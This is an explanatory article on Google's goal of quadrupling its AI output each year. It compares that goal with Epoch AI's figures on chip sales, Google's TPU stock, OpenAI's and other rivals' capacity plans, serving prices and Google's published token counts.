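Google's target of fourfold growth a year is well above the recent growth in the world's supply of AI chips, but close to the growth in computing power at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The table compares the target with measured growth rates, most of them from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI through company accounts, analysts' reports and satellite images. The token counts are Google's own.

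| What is growing | Yearly factor | Doubling time | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's target | 4 | 6 months | AI output, probably tokens generated |
| AI chips sold worldwide, since 2022 | 3.3 | 7 months | Theoretical operations per second of each quarter's sales |
| AI chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | The same |
| World capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6 | 5.5 months | What the chips can serve, given their memory and connections |
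| Google's TPUs, year to September 2025 | 4.3 | 5.7 months | Theoretical operations per second of all TPUs sold since late 2022 |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | about 4 | 6 months | Theoretical operations per second |
| OpenAI's data centres, 2023–2025 | about 3 | 7.5 months | Electrical power |
| Training of frontier models, since 2020 | 5 | 5 months | Operations used to train a model |
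| Price of a fixed level of capability | falls 9- to 900-fold | halves in 1.2 to 3.8 months | Price of serving |
| Google's tokens, all products, May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.6 | 4.4 months | Tokens read and generated |
| Google's tokens, model APIs, year to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6 | 5.5 months | Tokens processed for developers and companies |

### The world's supply of chips

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the count is the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divided by the H100's figure and multiplied by the number of chips. An Ironwood TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s.

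The institute used financial reports and other disclosures to estimate how much computing power the main chip designers had sold each quarter, then fitted a constant growth rate for the period since 2022. Computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Google's fourfold annual target is just inside that range.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a newer estimate, dated 29 October 2026, of 2.5-fold growth a year. Epoch AI described the 3.3-fold figure as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so both estimates measure growth in new chips. They differ mainly because the newer one starts in 2024 and so leaves out 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy the H100 after ChatGPT's release.

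The 2.5-fold rate therefore better describes current growth. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found the evidence for this was not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been between product generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

Google's target would multiply its serving capacity by roughly 1,000 over five years. In the same period, quarterly chip sales would multiply by about 390 if they grew 3.3-fold a year, and by about 100 if they grew 2.5-fold a year. The total stock of chips would grow at nearly the same rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. If annual sales then grew 2.5-fold each year, the stock would be about 110 times as large by the end of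 2030.

If Google's hardware grew only 2.5-fold a year, each unit would have to deliver 60% more every year to reach the target. If software doubled each unit's output every year, as Vahdat's estimate of its contribution implies, Google could meet the target without increasing its share of the world's new chips.

Counting operations per second also understates progress in serving. A chip generating text often waits for data from memory, so faster memory can raise its output even if its arithmetic gets no faster. For this reason, Epoch AI says H100-equivalents are most accurate for training. In November 2026 it published an index that also accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its theoretical computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index compares hardware, so gains from more efficient models would be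 additional. However, the figures cover only one year, and the timing of a new chip generation could explain much of the growth.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) had given a lower figure in May, 3.4-fold a year. It calculated how quickly Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run one open model, Kimi K2.6, and corrected the result using 111 test runs of the previous version. It then projected growth from the trends in arithmetic speed (3.4-fold a year) and memory bandwidth (4.1-fold), taking the slower of the two as the long-run limit.

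### Google's own chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's installed computing power at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of them, with an estimated range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

According to Epoch AI's quarterly data, cumulative TPU sales since late 2022 grew from about 650,000 H100-equivalents by September 2024 to 2.8 million by September 2025, a 4.3-fold increase. Doubling every six months means a fourfold increase per year, so Google's stock of TPUs was already growing slightly faster than the target pace in the year before Vahdat's talk.

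Growth has probably slowed since. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That was double the previous quarter, but only 2.5 times the estimate for the same quarter of 2025. If shipments in the first quarter of 2026 were about the same as in the second, cumulative shipments would have reached about 8 million by September, 2.9 times the total a year earlier. Google's own stock of TPUs probably grew by less, because Google has begun selling TPU systems to other companies. Even if it grew 2.9-fold, efficiency gains would have to multiply output by another 1.4 to reach the target, which is equivalent to fourfold growth a year.

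An older estimate can't be used as the starting point for a longer trend. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reported Epoch AI's estimate that Google's TPUs were equivalent to at least 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI based that comparison on 16-bit arithmetic, so dividing the 2026 figure by the older one would give a false growth rate.

None of these figures covers serving alone. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business, which includes the Gemini models it serves to companies and the machines it rents out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving together. The estimate ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because Google doesn't publish the split.

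### Rivals' plans

OpenAI has disclosed that its electrical power capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year, which matches Google's target pace without counting any gain from software.

OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 by the end of the year, its power supply will grow 2.5-fold annually. With the same improvement per watt as before, its computing power would grow about 3.3-fold, and software would have to add only 20% a year to reach fourfold growth in output. OpenAI has more room than Google to grow by taking over capacity that others now use. It rents nearly all its chips and uses perhaps a tenth of the world's supply, while Google already owns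 a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

Amazon aims to start running a gigawatt of its own Trainium chips for the AI company Anthropic during 2026. This figure is again an amount of power, and it covers only one customer, so it doesn't show how fast Amazon's total capacity is growing. For Microsoft, a rough comparison can be made from spending. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the largest cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, was growing by about 70% a year, and estimated that this growth would increase computing capacity two- to threefold annually.

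The model developers that rent from these companies are increasing their spending faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Some of that growth may reflect higher prices, since the hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

Longer-range plans are also stated in gigawatts. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two finance companies have arranged to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure by the end of 2028. Comparing such a plan directly with Google's thousandfold target would make the rivals look far slower than they are, because computing capacity has been growing faster than power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.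 Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months over about the same period. Over five years, these rates would give a 64-fold increase in power and a 380-fold increase in computing capacity.

### Training compute and serving prices

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the most capable language models of their time has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. This is faster than Google's target and twice as fast as recent growth in chip sales. A developer can increase the computing power used for training faster than it buys chips, by assigning more of its existing chips to one training run or by letting the run last longer. Neither method adds serving capacity, and chips can't answer users' requests while they are assigned to training.

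Prices have fallen even faster. Epoch AI finds that the price of serving a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even a 9-fold decline is more than twice the fourfold yearly gain in output per dollar that Google would need on a flat budget. But these figures, like the 60-fold yearly fall in cost that Patel cited, are for a fixed level of quality, while customers move to better models. A seller can also cut its price by accepting a lower profit, which adds no capacity.

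### Google's token counts

Google publishes separate token counts for all its products and for its application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, collected the 2025 figures for all products from Google's announcements. By May 2026, Google put the total at 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 3,200 trillion a month.

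| Announced | Tokens a month, all products | Doubling time since previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | – |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | 2 months |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | 7 months |
| May 2026 | about 3,200 trillion | 5.5 months |

The total grew 6.6-fold in a year, which fits Shah's July 2026 report that Google's data centres were processing seven times as many tokens as a year earlier. Much of that growth came from the jump between May and July 2025. From July 2025 to May 2026 the total grew 3.2-fold, equivalent to fourfold a year, which is almost exactly the target pace.

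The API series has grown at a similar rate. On its third-quarter 2026 earnings call, Alphabet reported nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its model APIs, up 40% from the previous quarter. At that rate, volume doubles in just over six months. Pichai had reported 7 billion a minute a year earlier, so volume grew about 4.6-fold over the year.

Google's token counts for all products and for its API shouldn't be joined into one series or added together, because the first probably includes the second, along with AI summaries in Google Search and conversations in the Gemini app. The count for all products was equivalent to 72 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, while the API count for the second quarter works out at about 23 billion a minute.

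Both series come close to the target, but they count all tokens processed, both input and output, while Vahdat's restated target refers to tokens generated. Epoch AI assumed eight input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, about 130 million of Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second would be generated. If users send longer documents, the published totals will rise even if the models generate no more text.

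Tokens also differ greatly in how much computing they require. Epoch AI calculated that the world's Blackwell chips, running the same model, could generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, in response to prompts of 128,000. A company that served more coding agents, which often work with very long prompts, could therefore greatly expand its capacity but report little growth in generated tokens.

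Agents can also raise the count. Lohmeyer told Shah that agents increase the number of requests to a model 50- or 100-fold compared with other uses, because one instruction can set several agents working in parallel. Models that reason at length before answering also use more tokens per question. All of this work uses chips, so a measure of capacity should include it, but a tenfold rise in tokens needn't mean ten times as many users or as much useful work.

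When Google's machines are full, its token counts are a fair guide to how much it can deliver, but they leave out the requests it turns away. When growth slowed in the autumn of 2025, Tunguz suggested that Google might be restricting free users or running out of data centre space, and Pichai's remarks to staff about Veo support the idea that supply was limiting usage. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the world's capacity to serve them. That estimate relies partly on tokens Google had already delivered, so it doesn't measure how many more tokens customers would have used if Google had been able to supply them.
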